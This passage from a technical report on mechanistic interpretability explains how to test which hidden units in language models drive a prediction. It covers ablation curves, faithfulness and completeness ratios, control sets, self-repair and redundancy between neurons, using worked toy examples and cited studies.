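When units are removed from the top of the ranking down, the loss rises to 0.974 and then falls, because the last unit removed was lowering the true token's probability. When they are removed from the bottom up, that unit goes first, so the loss falls before it rises. In a full ranking by signed effect, the units at the bottom lower the true token's probability the most, and removing them changes the prediction a lot. To test whether low-ranked units are dispensable, the experimenter should order the units by absolute effect.

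Keeping the top k units is the same as removing units from the bottom until k remain, so with a single ordering, the second and third tests (sufficiency and dispensability) share their runs. Sufficiency is measured when only 20 or 200 units are left, and dispensability when only the few thousand lowest-ranked units have been removed. Doubling the number of units kept at one end of the curve, and the number removed at the other, covers all 458,752 units of Llama 3.1 8B at one position in fewer than 40 runs.

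The first point of the top-down curve is the measured effect of the top-ranked unit, so no other order can start higher, and this point doesn't test the ranking. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly argues that a method that scores input words by zeroing them should in theory do best on deletion tests that record the change in probability, because it measures the same thing. For units, the ranking guarantees the highest value only at the first removal, since the most damaging pair need not include the most damaging single unit. The curve becomes informative from the second unit onwards, and more so if the test uses a different reference value from the one used to produce the ranking.

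The top units can be important even if removing the first few has little effect. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin and colleagues (2026) found small sets of neurons in large models where masking some of the set had little effect, but masking all of it sharply raised perplexity. Stopping after a few removals would have missed these sets.

### Faithfulness and completeness

To compare results across texts and models, researchers put them on a common scale. Let m be a score that is higher when the model favours the right answer, such as the margin. Let m(all) be its value in the unmodified model, m(none) its value with every tested unit ablated, m(S) its value with only the set S kept, and m(not S) its value with only S ablated. Arora and colleagues use two ratios, with each numerator and denominator averaged over a set of texts:

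faithfulness = (m(S) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(not S) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

A faithfulness of 1 means that S alone gives the full score, and 0 means that keeping S is no better than keeping nothing. For completeness, lower values are better. A completeness of 0 means that removing S lowers the score as much as removing everything, so nothing important is missing from S, and 1 means that removing S makes no difference.

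Both ratios depend on the reference value, which determines m(none) and the other ablated scores. Suppose the three units' average contributions over comparison texts are 1.4, 0.2 and −0.5. With the log-odds as the score, m(all) is 2.0, while m(none) is 0 under zero ablation and 1.1 under mean ablation.

| Set S | Faithfulness, zero | Completeness, zero | Faithfulness, mean | Completeness, mean |
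|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Unit 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Unit 1 looks like the better explanation under zero ablation and unit 2 under mean ablation, because most of unit 1's contribution is the same on every text. The value of 1.25 is above 1 because zeroing the rest also removed the opposing unit. The two ratios in each row add up to 1, but only because contributions in this toy model are additive. In a real model they can both be high, for instance if other units take over when S is removed.

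Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known because it was compiled from a program instead of trained. It computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the set of components, but resampling leaves it intact, so the connection can be left out. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of components cannot be the correct one for a prompt until someone has specified the ablation.

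The floor, m(none), should also be measured by ablating exactly the units under test. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) keeps a set of MLP neurons and replaces the other neurons from layer 16 upwards with their means, while attention and the earlier layers run normally. But its floor replaces every attention head and every MLP neuron. An empty set would still have working attention and sixteen intact layers, so it could score well above 0.

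When the recovered share is calculated for a single prediction, its denominator is the main danger. Miller and colleagues re-examined a circuit (a set of components that together are supposed to explain a behaviour) that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small. Its attention heads complete sentences about two people with the right name. When the earlier researchers kept these heads and ablated the others, they recovered 87% of the average margin. On individual prompts, the recovered share ranged from below 0% to tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues write that the circuit does the task faithfully "on average, but not for many single data points".

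Some of that spread comes from dividing by small numbers. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.3. The ratio of the averages is 95%, while the average of the two ratios is 195%. A study of one prediction has no other prompts to average over, so it should report m(all), m(none) and m(S) along with the ratio, and should not use the ratio if m(all) and m(none) are close.

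### Controls

A steeply rising curve means little unless the experimenter compares it with curves for other units. The table lists the main controls and what each requires.

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Needs other texts? |
|---|---|---|
| Random units, with the same number in each layer | Any removal of this size from these layers does the same damage | No |
| Random units, moved equally far | The size of the change caused the damage | A few, to measure each unit's usual spread |
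| Units with the largest activations | Picking active units works just as well | No |
| Groups shuffled between predictions, or another prediction's top units | These units matter on any text | Yes, and rankings for them |
| The chosen units, with values from other inputs | The damage came from losing the units' usual output | Yes |

The random control can change the conclusion. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the top 1% of units for each of several grammatical rules and replaced their activations with a mean. Accuracy on new sentences fell by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so about three quarters of the drop did not depend on which units the ranking chose.

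The effects of random sets also vary a lot. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, zeroed the 5% of neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model, that respond most distinctively to a given Python construct, such as "try". Wilam measured the loss at positions where the grammar fixes the next token and compared it with the loss after zeroing each of 200 random sets of the same size. At the end of pretraining, zeroing the chosen neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than the random average across 16 constructs. The effects of the random sets had a long tail, so Wilam did not express the difference in standard deviations.

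For one prediction, the safest comparison is to count how many random sets raise the loss at least as much as the chosen set. If 3 of 200 do, the chance of a random set doing so is about (3 + 1)/(200 + 1), or 2%. With 200 random sets, this estimate can't go below about 0.5%.

Random units are a weak comparison because most units do almost nothing on a given text. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) makes the test stricter by ablating more random neurons until the damage matches that from the chosen ones. It also ablates neurons with unusually large weights, and this hurt the model but did not reproduce the collapse caused by ablating the chosen neurons. A study of one prediction could instead draw its random units from those just below the cut-off, such as ranks 101 to 500.

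Another objection is that any unit would do damage if moved far enough. Moving random units equally far addresses this. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selected neurons specific to one language and moved their activations to the average for other languages. It then moved random neurons in the same layers equally far, relative to the usual spread of each neuron's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving the random neurons had about 1% of the effect. It also did equal damage to all languages, whereas moving the selected neurons mainly damaged the language they were selected for.

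Sign flips need the same kind of control, with an equal number of flips elsewhere. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) flipped residual stream coordinates whose signs are associated with a concept, and the logits of that concept's words fell by 5 to 22 on average, depending on the model. Flipping random coordinates, or a separate group, had no effect. The drop appeared only after about 200 to 500 flips, so ranking coordinates by the effect of flipping each one alone would have shown very little.

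Shilov and colleagues compared scores and found that activation size alone is a poor way to choose units. Their shuffled groups did no better. Shuffling requires groups from many predictions, so a simpler control is to remove the units that rank highest for an unrelated prediction. Han and colleagues did this with whole domains. Zeroing neurons chosen for other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.3 percentage points, while zeroing the language neurons lowered it by 8.5.

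Values from other inputs are the control that Yavuz's capital-city neurons failed after passing the random one.

Computation rarely limits these tests. Each control set takes one run, so 200 random sets at each of three sizes take 600 runs, fewer than measuring 2,000 candidates one by one. A single-prediction study can include random, distance-matched and activation-ranked controls, values from a few dozen other texts, and one or two unrelated rankings. It cannot include properly shuffled groups or test whether the list works on new examples.

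### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues provide the best evidence that a short list of hidden units can pass both the necessity and sufficiency tests. They used four types of sentence opening, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", after which the verb must agree with the subject. For each type, they ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of openings, then tested the ranking on 40 new pairs. The score was the margin between the two verb forms, and they ablated units by setting them to their mean values.

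MLP activations needed about a hundredth as many units as MLP outputs. The comparison also included the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the most common kind of learned feature. With integrated gradients as the ranking method, MLP activations still needed somewhat more units than SAE features. With RelP the difference disappeared, and the 200 or so neurons mentioned earlier had a faithfulness close to 1 and a completeness close to 0. The SAE's error term could join the set whenever its score was high enough, so the test was not biased against the features.

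The result also held when the ranking used no paired sentences and scored each activation relative to zero. The test still used means as reference values, even though the ranking had not used them to choose the neurons.

However, the ranking averaged each neuron's score over the 300 training pairs, and the two ratios are averages over the test sentences, so a neuron on the list may be inactive in a particular sentence. These sentences follow fixed patterns, so the neurons should behave more uniformly across them than across ordinary text. Still, explaining the prediction for one sentence requires computing the ranking and testing it on that sentence.

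Their experiment with a single neuron comes closer to this. They asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and examined neuron 8079 in layer 23, the highest-scoring neuron in a group they labelled "say a capital". They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. For most questions, some factor switched the model's top answer from the capital, such as "Austin", to the state, "Texas". A factor of 0 is zero ablation, while a sign flip would be a factor of −1, which they did not try on this neuron across the 50 questions.

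This is a large effect for one unit among 458,752, but the answer switched on only some of the questions. Explaining why the model said "Austin" therefore requires running the intervention on the Dallas question itself. Even a switch there would show only that the answer depended on this neuron, which is one of the 257 listed for that question.

### How far one example's neurons carry over

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured how much the important neurons change from one example to the next. It covered six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. The list for each task contained the units selected in at least half of the examples. The table gives results for a version of integrated gradients, then for RelP.

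| | Attention heads and whole MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that are on the task's list | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when zeroing the task's own list instead of another task's | 0.7, 5.4 points | 29.4, 26.8 points |

Lists of whole components were stable from example to example, but they were nearly the same for every task. Lists of neurons were specific to their task, but they included only a small part of the neurons that scored highly on any one example. Zeroing the few recurring neurons usually lowered accuracy more than zeroing an equal number of random neurons. The exception was the task of choosing between two names, where zeroing them left accuracy unchanged. The main conclusions also held with mean ablation.

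The 4% figure may exaggerate the differences between examples. The top 10% in these models is at least 22,000 neurons, about a hundred times as many as Arora and colleagues needed for agreement. Most of them probably have tiny effects, and small changes in wording could easily reorder them. Reuse stayed low with smaller sets, but the smallest still contained more than 2,000 neurons. A few dozen neurons with strong effects could recur in every example and hardly affect the percentage.

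The study gives good reason not to use a task's list to explain a single prediction, or a single prediction's list to explain the task. The two scoring methods also disagreed. For the same task, only 16% of the neurons that appeared on at least one list appeared on both. Different lists can both pass a necessity test, so passing does not show that a list is the only possible explanation.

### Stable rankings that fail

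Repeating a ranking shows whether it is reproducible, which is a much weaker property than being correct. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested reproducibility and correctness separately in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. Their "neurons" are rows of weight matrices in both attention and MLPs, a wider category than the hidden units in this report. They ranked all the rows of Llama 3.1 8B by several methods, using 128 text samples, and then zeroed either the lowest or the highest 30%.

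The table gives their perplexities as average log-loss. Stability is the rank correlation between scores from 8 samples and scores from all 128. LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that RelP derives from.

| Ranking | Stability | Loss without the lowest 30% | Loss without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights × activation size | 0.9998 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 11.8 | 13.7 |
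| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 4.6 | 14.2 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 4.2 | 14.2 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 6.7 | 15.9 |

The two most stable rankings performed worst. Removing the rows ranked least important by mean activation left the model about as bad as guessing uniformly among its roughly 128,000 tokens. Mean activations stabilize after a few samples because they are easy to estimate, whether or not the model depends on them.

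Removing the top-ranked rows hardly separates the methods, because zeroing the top 30% destroys the model whichever method ranked them, so the informative test is removing the lowest-ranked rows. Eswar and colleagues' summary score obscures the differences in that test because it subtracts one perplexity from the other, and the larger one largely determines the result. Integrated gradients score less than twice as well as mean activation, although removing the rows they rank lowest gives a perplexity about 1,400 times lower.

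A common objection to ablation is that removing parts of a network puts it in states it never met in training. Zeroing the same number of rows in both removals does not necessarily cancel this disruption, because zeroing rows with large outputs changes the network's state more than zeroing rows with small outputs. The claim that the comparison is safe from the objection would hold if the disruption depended only on the number of rows.

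The layer-matched control is more convincing. Random rows, taken in the same numbers from the same layers as the lowest-ranked 30%, gave a perplexity of 1,301 for integrated gradients, against 98 for the rows the method chose. Surprisingly, the random rows for LRP gave 459 and the chosen ones 830. LRP had identified layers where some rows could be removed, but its choice of rows within those layers was worse than chance.

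The audit shows that agreement between repeated runs cannot replace a removal test. It concerns average loss over a corpus after very large removals, and it doesn't show which method best ranks the units behind one prediction. It is also not presented as evidence that the top rows are necessary.

A ranking can be reproducible and still miss the units that affect the prediction. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) helps explain why by distinguishing the information that a unit encodes from the information that the model uses. Researchers at the time often trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to read a property such as grammatical gender from a model's activations, and ranked units by how much they helped the probe. Such a ranking can favour a unit that tracks gender perfectly even if no later layer uses that unit.

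Antverg and Belinkov studied the 768 coordinates of each word's representation in multilingual BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. The best ranking for choosing coordinates for a probe differed from the best ranking for finding coordinates that affect the model's output. Ranking coordinates by how much their averages differ between, say, masculine and feminine words usually did worse than the other rankings with probes but better in interventions.

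The choice of intervention mattered even more. Zeroing about 400 coordinates in layer 2 usually left the model's predictions unchanged. With the 50 top-ranked coordinates for Spanish gender in that layer set to zero, 1% of predictions were wrong. With the same 50 shifted towards the values typical of the other gender, 49% were wrong, and in 37% of cases the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. These coordinates would have seemed unimportant if they had only been tested by zeroing.

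The shifts were large, up to eight times the average difference between the two genders, so part of the effect may come from activations that don't normally occur. Shifting the lowest-ranked coordinates had no effect, but this is a weak control for the ranking by average difference, because those coordinates differ least between the genders and so were barely shifted.

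## When units back each other up and single effects are too small

A unit can support a prediction and still have an effect of zero if another unit provides the same support. Testing one unit at a time then misses both.

### Two units where one would do

Suppose two hidden units each have an activation of 1. A downstream unit g equals their sum, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, and the true token's log-odds are −1 + 3g.

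| Intervention | Sum | g | Log-odds | Log-loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.127 | – |
| Zero one unit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.127 | 0 |
| Zero both units | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.313 | +1.186 |
| Flip one unit | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.313 | +1.186 |

Zeroing either unit alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep g at 1. The gradient score is also zero, since g is flat when the sum is 2. Flipping one unit changes g as much as zeroing both, because its new value of −1 cancels the other unit's 1.

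This works only because there are two units. With three, the sum is 3, and flipping one lowers it to 1, so g stays at 1 and the flip has no effect either.

Even with two units, the flip does not show that the flipped unit was necessary, because the model would have made exactly the same prediction without it. The loss rose because the flipped unit supplied a signal against the true token, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A flip can therefore reveal a unit that zeroing misses, but the experimenter still has to find out what the units that back it up were doing.

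Integrated gradients do better here if both units move together from 0 to 1. g rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of that path, then stays flat. Each unit gets a score of 0.593, half the joint effect, which is a reasonable split.

### Copies and backups

In the example, both units were active from the start. Single effects can also be too small when a later component contributes little in the unmodified run but changes its output once the experimenter removes something earlier. The rest of this section calls the first case copies and the second backups.

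Whether a unit is a copy or a backup affects how much credit it should get. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. Both are responsible, although taking away one bullet would not have saved the prisoner. A backup is more like a cancer that would have killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand later if he had survived Sarajevo, which is no part of the explanation of his actual death. Crediting copies and not backups seems right for explaining a prediction, but someone who wants to delete a behaviour from the model needs to find the backups too.

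To tell a pure copy from a backup, the experimenter can store the later activations in both the unmodified run and the run with a unit removed. Removing the unit changes a backup's activation but not a pure copy's.

### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Researchers first described backups in 2022, among the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose the right name when completing a sentence about two people. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of these heads are mainly responsible for producing the name. Removing all three lowers the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads make up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

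In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For every layer, they calculated how much its output added directly to the logit of the model's top token. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

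McGrath and colleagues found that, in most layers, replacing the layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would, even though replacing it also disturbs the layers that follow. When they replaced attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

The late MLPs, which normally lowered the top token's logit, also compensated by lowering it less after the replacement. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for backups.

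In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work had studied whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

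Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the logit. An average repair rate therefore can't be used to correct the measured effect on a single prediction.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides everything left in it by a smaller number. With S for the scale before the removal and S′ for the scale after it,

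change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5 even if no other component responds.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this part averages around 30% of a head's direct contribution across many layers, and they treat the figure as a rough indication. Zero ablation makes the problem worse. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, S/S′ was above 1 on every token with zeroing and on 91% of tokens with resampling. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale fixed. The rescaling can raise or lower the log-loss, as it does for confidence units.

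Much of the remaining repair in the last MLP came from a few neurons that had been cancelling part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the most active of these neurons restored 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases.

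The backup neurons changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest backups on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A list of backup neurons found on one text may therefore be of little use on another.

### Opposition that was already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda had doubted. In this account, the later components were already opposing the signal before it was removed, rather than switching on after the damage.

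In this study, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for about half of the margin between the two verdicts. In Llama 3 8B, giving a single neuron (number 11065 in layer 18) the activation it had on the other statement in the pair removed 52.7% of the total margin. A single unit can therefore sometimes have a very large effect, despite the problems described above.

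Ahmad and colleagues then set these core neurons to a series of values and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict. They call the setting a dose. A dose of 1 is the original activation, −1 is the activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. A component that switches on after damage should have a flat response that rises at some point. Most of the responses were close to straight lines instead:

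contribution = constant + slope × dose

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and negative for 52 of those. A negative slope means the component opposes the core neuron in proportion to the neuron's signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

If this is right, the fall of 0.3 in the earlier example is the head's net effect, after the opposition it triggers, and does not understate the head's importance. The opposing neuron may also be visible in the original ranking, before anything is removed, as a unit with a negative effect, whereas a dormant backup has no effect there.

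The evidence covers one task at one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the later components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They also tested the name-completion heads in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. This is good evidence for standing opposition, but it doesn't rule out true backups elsewhere.

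Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the true-or-false task, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The difference in method makes this gap less surprising. The true-or-false task swapped one natural activation for another, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas removing a component usually does.

### How attention hides effects

Copies can also be at different positions in the text. Attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. It computes a score for each position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so if one score falls, the weights on the other positions rise.

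Edin and colleagues give an example with three positions. The weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores moves all the weight to the other position, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

The gradient has the same blind spot. If s is a position's weight and v is what its value contributes to the logit per unit of weight,

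slope for that position's score = s × (v − weighted average of v over all positions)

When every position with a substantial weight contributes about the same amount, v is close to the average and the slope is close to zero. If a hidden unit at an earlier position works by drawing attention to that position, its gradient score is also close to zero, because the gradient passes through this slope. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do for saturated attention, does not help, because even the exact effect of removing one attention score is nearly zero. RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it gives the unit no credit for drawing attention to its position.

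GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, changes only the backward pass. It recomputes the softmax there at a temperature of 2, which evens out the weights. Suppose the three weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, with the same values as before. The formula gives a slope of 0.005 for the first position. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the slope rises to 0.031, about six times as much, because the third position's larger weight moves the average further from 1.

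GIM also holds the normalisation scale fixed and, like RelP, halves the gradient where the model multiplies two numbers. Edin and colleagues tested it on six datasets and seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It usually identified the important input words better than other gradient methods. The temperature change helped in most of the models but sometimes made the scores worse in Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

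The GIM paper says the improvement may not come from correcting for self-repair, since a higher temperature also changes the gradient in other ways. The paper scored input words and whole-layer representations rather than hidden units, so how well GIM ranks hidden units is an open question. GIM would not help with the two units in the clipped sum, because that sum has no softmax.

### Groups of neurons that share a job

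Shilov and colleagues, whose comparison of gradient scores appeared earlier, ran the largest study of hidden units that work together. They looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without deciding beforehand what the groups should do.

1. For each of ten million prompts, they again took the top five neurons in each layer, scored by activation × gradient.
2. They counted how often each pair of neurons appeared together and compared the count with what the neurons' separate frequencies would predict. This prevents two neurons from being linked only because both are common.
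3. They linked the pairs that appeared together unusually often, and an algorithm divided the resulting network into densely connected groups. They repeated this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. They put the groups through the same three tests as in the comparison of scores, on another ten million prompts. A group that passes is both necessary and sufficient within the tested layers.

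The tests again exempt the few "always on" neurons, Shilov and colleagues' term for neurons that matter on a large share of prompts. A group can pass the tests in only some of the layers it spans.

The six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" are one such group. Each is in a different layer, from layer 2 to layer 14. On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing all six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original prediction, while removing six random neurons changed almost nothing. Removing every MLP neuron in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, gave only 3.15. When only the six are removed, the remaining neurons probably push the prediction further from the original.

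To see what each of the six neurons contributes, Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group passes and switched off all the other MLP neurons in the group's layers, except the always-on ones. They tried all 64 combinations of the six.

| Members of the group kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 14 and 5 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
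| All except layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is by far the strongest on its own, yet removing it from the full group hardly changes the group's effect. Two well-chosen neurons do nearly as well as all six, and better than the other four. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, with unequal votes that can partly replace each other.

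All six neurons would probably rank near the bottom if ablated one at a time, although together they determine the prediction. The figures in the table do not prove this, because they were measured with the other neurons in those layers already off. They also do not show whether the six are copies or backups, because later neurons in the group recompute their activations whenever an earlier one is missing.

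In another group, removing a single neuron has a large effect. The group's seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. After a passage about malware that disguises itself as "Delta.exe", the model predicts "Delta" again, but without the group it predicts "location". Removing only neuron 6134 in layer 23 raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. This figure, too, comes from a model without the other neurons in those layers, some of which might have compensated for the loss. The result still shows that a group's members need not be interchangeable, so the experimenter has to test each group to find out whether they are.

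At least one group passed the tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts, compared with about 3% for shuffled groups. The share falls to 8.7% if a group must account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. A group that passes in one layer explains only that layer's contribution to the prediction. The most common kind of group, 42.3% of those classified, completes stock phrases such as "each other".

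For the remaining 90% of prompts, there may be no small group of neurons responsible for the prediction, or the method may have missed it. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last position, and at each setting the algorithm put every neuron in only one group, although a neuron may belong to several. Redundancy is a more basic problem because the search begins with a gradient score. It can find partly redundant neurons like the "an" group, which still have some slope, but it would miss the two units in the clipped sum, whose slopes are exactly zero.

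### Removing a direction instead of a unit

When many units write the same information into the residual stream, removing the information may be easier than finding all the units. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compares the two approaches in a 125-million-parameter language model.

Oskin gave a quarter of each MLP's budget to units that compute explicit logical combinations. Each unit takes two inputs, A and B, between 0 and 1, and produces A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A but not B"). One of the easiest units to interpret is in the first layer and separates frequent tokens such as commas and "the" from content words such as "Nintendo".

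The unit seemed to have a clear function, but removing its output changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Flipping B, which exchanges "B" and "not B" rather than reversing the sign of an activation, also changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. Anyone who relied on these two tests would have dismissed the unit.

Oskin then removed the direction that represents the same distinction from the first layer's output. If x is the output vector and v is a vector of length 1 along the direction,

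x′ = x − (x·v)v

Removing the direction v takes away every unit's contribution along it at once. In the clipped-sum example, if both units write along the same vector, removing that direction is the same as zeroing both units. In Oskin's model, removing v raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. Removing the direction of a second readable unit, which tracks sentence boundaries, raised the loss 228 times as much as removing a random one.

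The large ratios depend on a weak control. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space usually carries very little of the layer's output, so removing it has almost no effect, and an effect 148 times as large could still be small. A fairer control would be a direction that carries as much of the output's variation as the one being tested. The results also come from a single training run of a small, unusual model.

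This test is also limited as a defense of a particular unit, because it shows that the model uses the distinction but not how much the unit contributed to it. Oskin concludes only that the unit's activity is good evidence that the model is using the distinction. To measure the contribution, the experimenter can calculate each unit's share of the MLP's output along v as a(w·v), where a is the unit's activation and w its output vector. The shares add up exactly to that output, apart from any constant term. The experimenter can then remove the units with the largest shares together to test whether they were responsible.

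Later layers may also write the same information back into the stream. If removing a direction after one layer has little effect, it is worth removing it after every later layer as well. As with a single unit, the experimenter can replace x·v with its average instead of zero.

### Signs of redundancy

No single measurement proves that units are backing each other up, but several results should make the experimenter suspect it.

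| Result | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
| Zeroing a unit has no effect, but flipping it has a large one | The flipped value is one the unit never takes |
| A unit adds a lot directly to the true token's logit, but removing it changes little | A later unit opposes it in proportion to its signal |
| Removing a group lowers the log-odds by more than the sum of its members' single effects | The larger removal puts later layers in an unfamiliar state |
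| The prediction survives both keeping only a set of units and removing that set | Attention and the untested layers can make the prediction alone |
| Later activations change when a unit is removed | The later units simply take input from it |

The third comparison should use log-odds because log-loss can make units seem to back each other up when they don't. In the earlier model with three additive units, zeroing units 1 and 2 together raises the loss by 0.847 nats, while their separate effects add up to 0.533. Neither unit compensates for the other; the gap arises because the loss rises more steeply as the true token becomes less likely.

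### Testing units together

The simplest remedy is to remove the suspected units as a group. Good candidates are units with similar output vectors, units that are often important on the same prompts, and units whose activations change when another unit is removed. Random groups from the same layers again serve as the control.

The result of ablating both units still depends on the reference values. If the two units in the clipped sum each average 0.5 over the comparison texts, replacing both with their averages leaves a sum of 1, and g does not change. Mean ablation would then miss the redundancy. Setting both units to zero, or to their values on texts where neither is active, would reveal it.

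Gong and colleagues propose a more selective test for finding a unit's backups:

1. Measure the effect of removing each candidate from the intact model.
2. Remove the suspected primary units and keep them out.
3. Remove each candidate again, in addition, and measure how much further the prediction changes.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

In the clipped sum, the second unit has an effect of 0 while the first unit is present and 1.186 once the first unit is removed. An irrelevant unit has no effect in either case. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, gradient and single effect in the intact model, so no score based on those three numbers can always tell them apart.

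They tried the method on the name-completion heads in GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads and ranking the other 141. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they removed three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, worse than chance. The growth therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

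The ranking still contained false alarms near the top, so it is best to confirm the leading candidates by removing them as a group. Gong and colleagues worked with attention heads, but the procedure is the same for hidden units. A list of 2,000 candidates takes 2,000 extra runs.

On a single prediction, growth in log-loss can mislead for the same reason as before. In the additive model, unit 2 has an effect of 0.186 nats at first and 0.500 nats after unit 1 is removed, so it looks like a backup, even though its effect on the log-odds is exactly 1 both times. Gong and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring changes in the logits and weighting them by the original model's probabilities in both conditions.

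The test also fails if too many partners remain. With three units in the clipped sum, removing one and then testing another shows no effect, because the third is enough to keep g at 1. The experimenter has to remove two of the units to see the effect of the third.

The experimenter can avoid that problem by removing the whole group, then restoring one unit at a time to its original activation. Restoring any one of the three units brings g back to 1 and lowers the loss by the full 1.186 nats. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that when any one of several routes is enough, removing parts of an intact model cannot reveal all the routes, but restoring parts of a damaged one can. The reverse is true when several parts are all needed at once.

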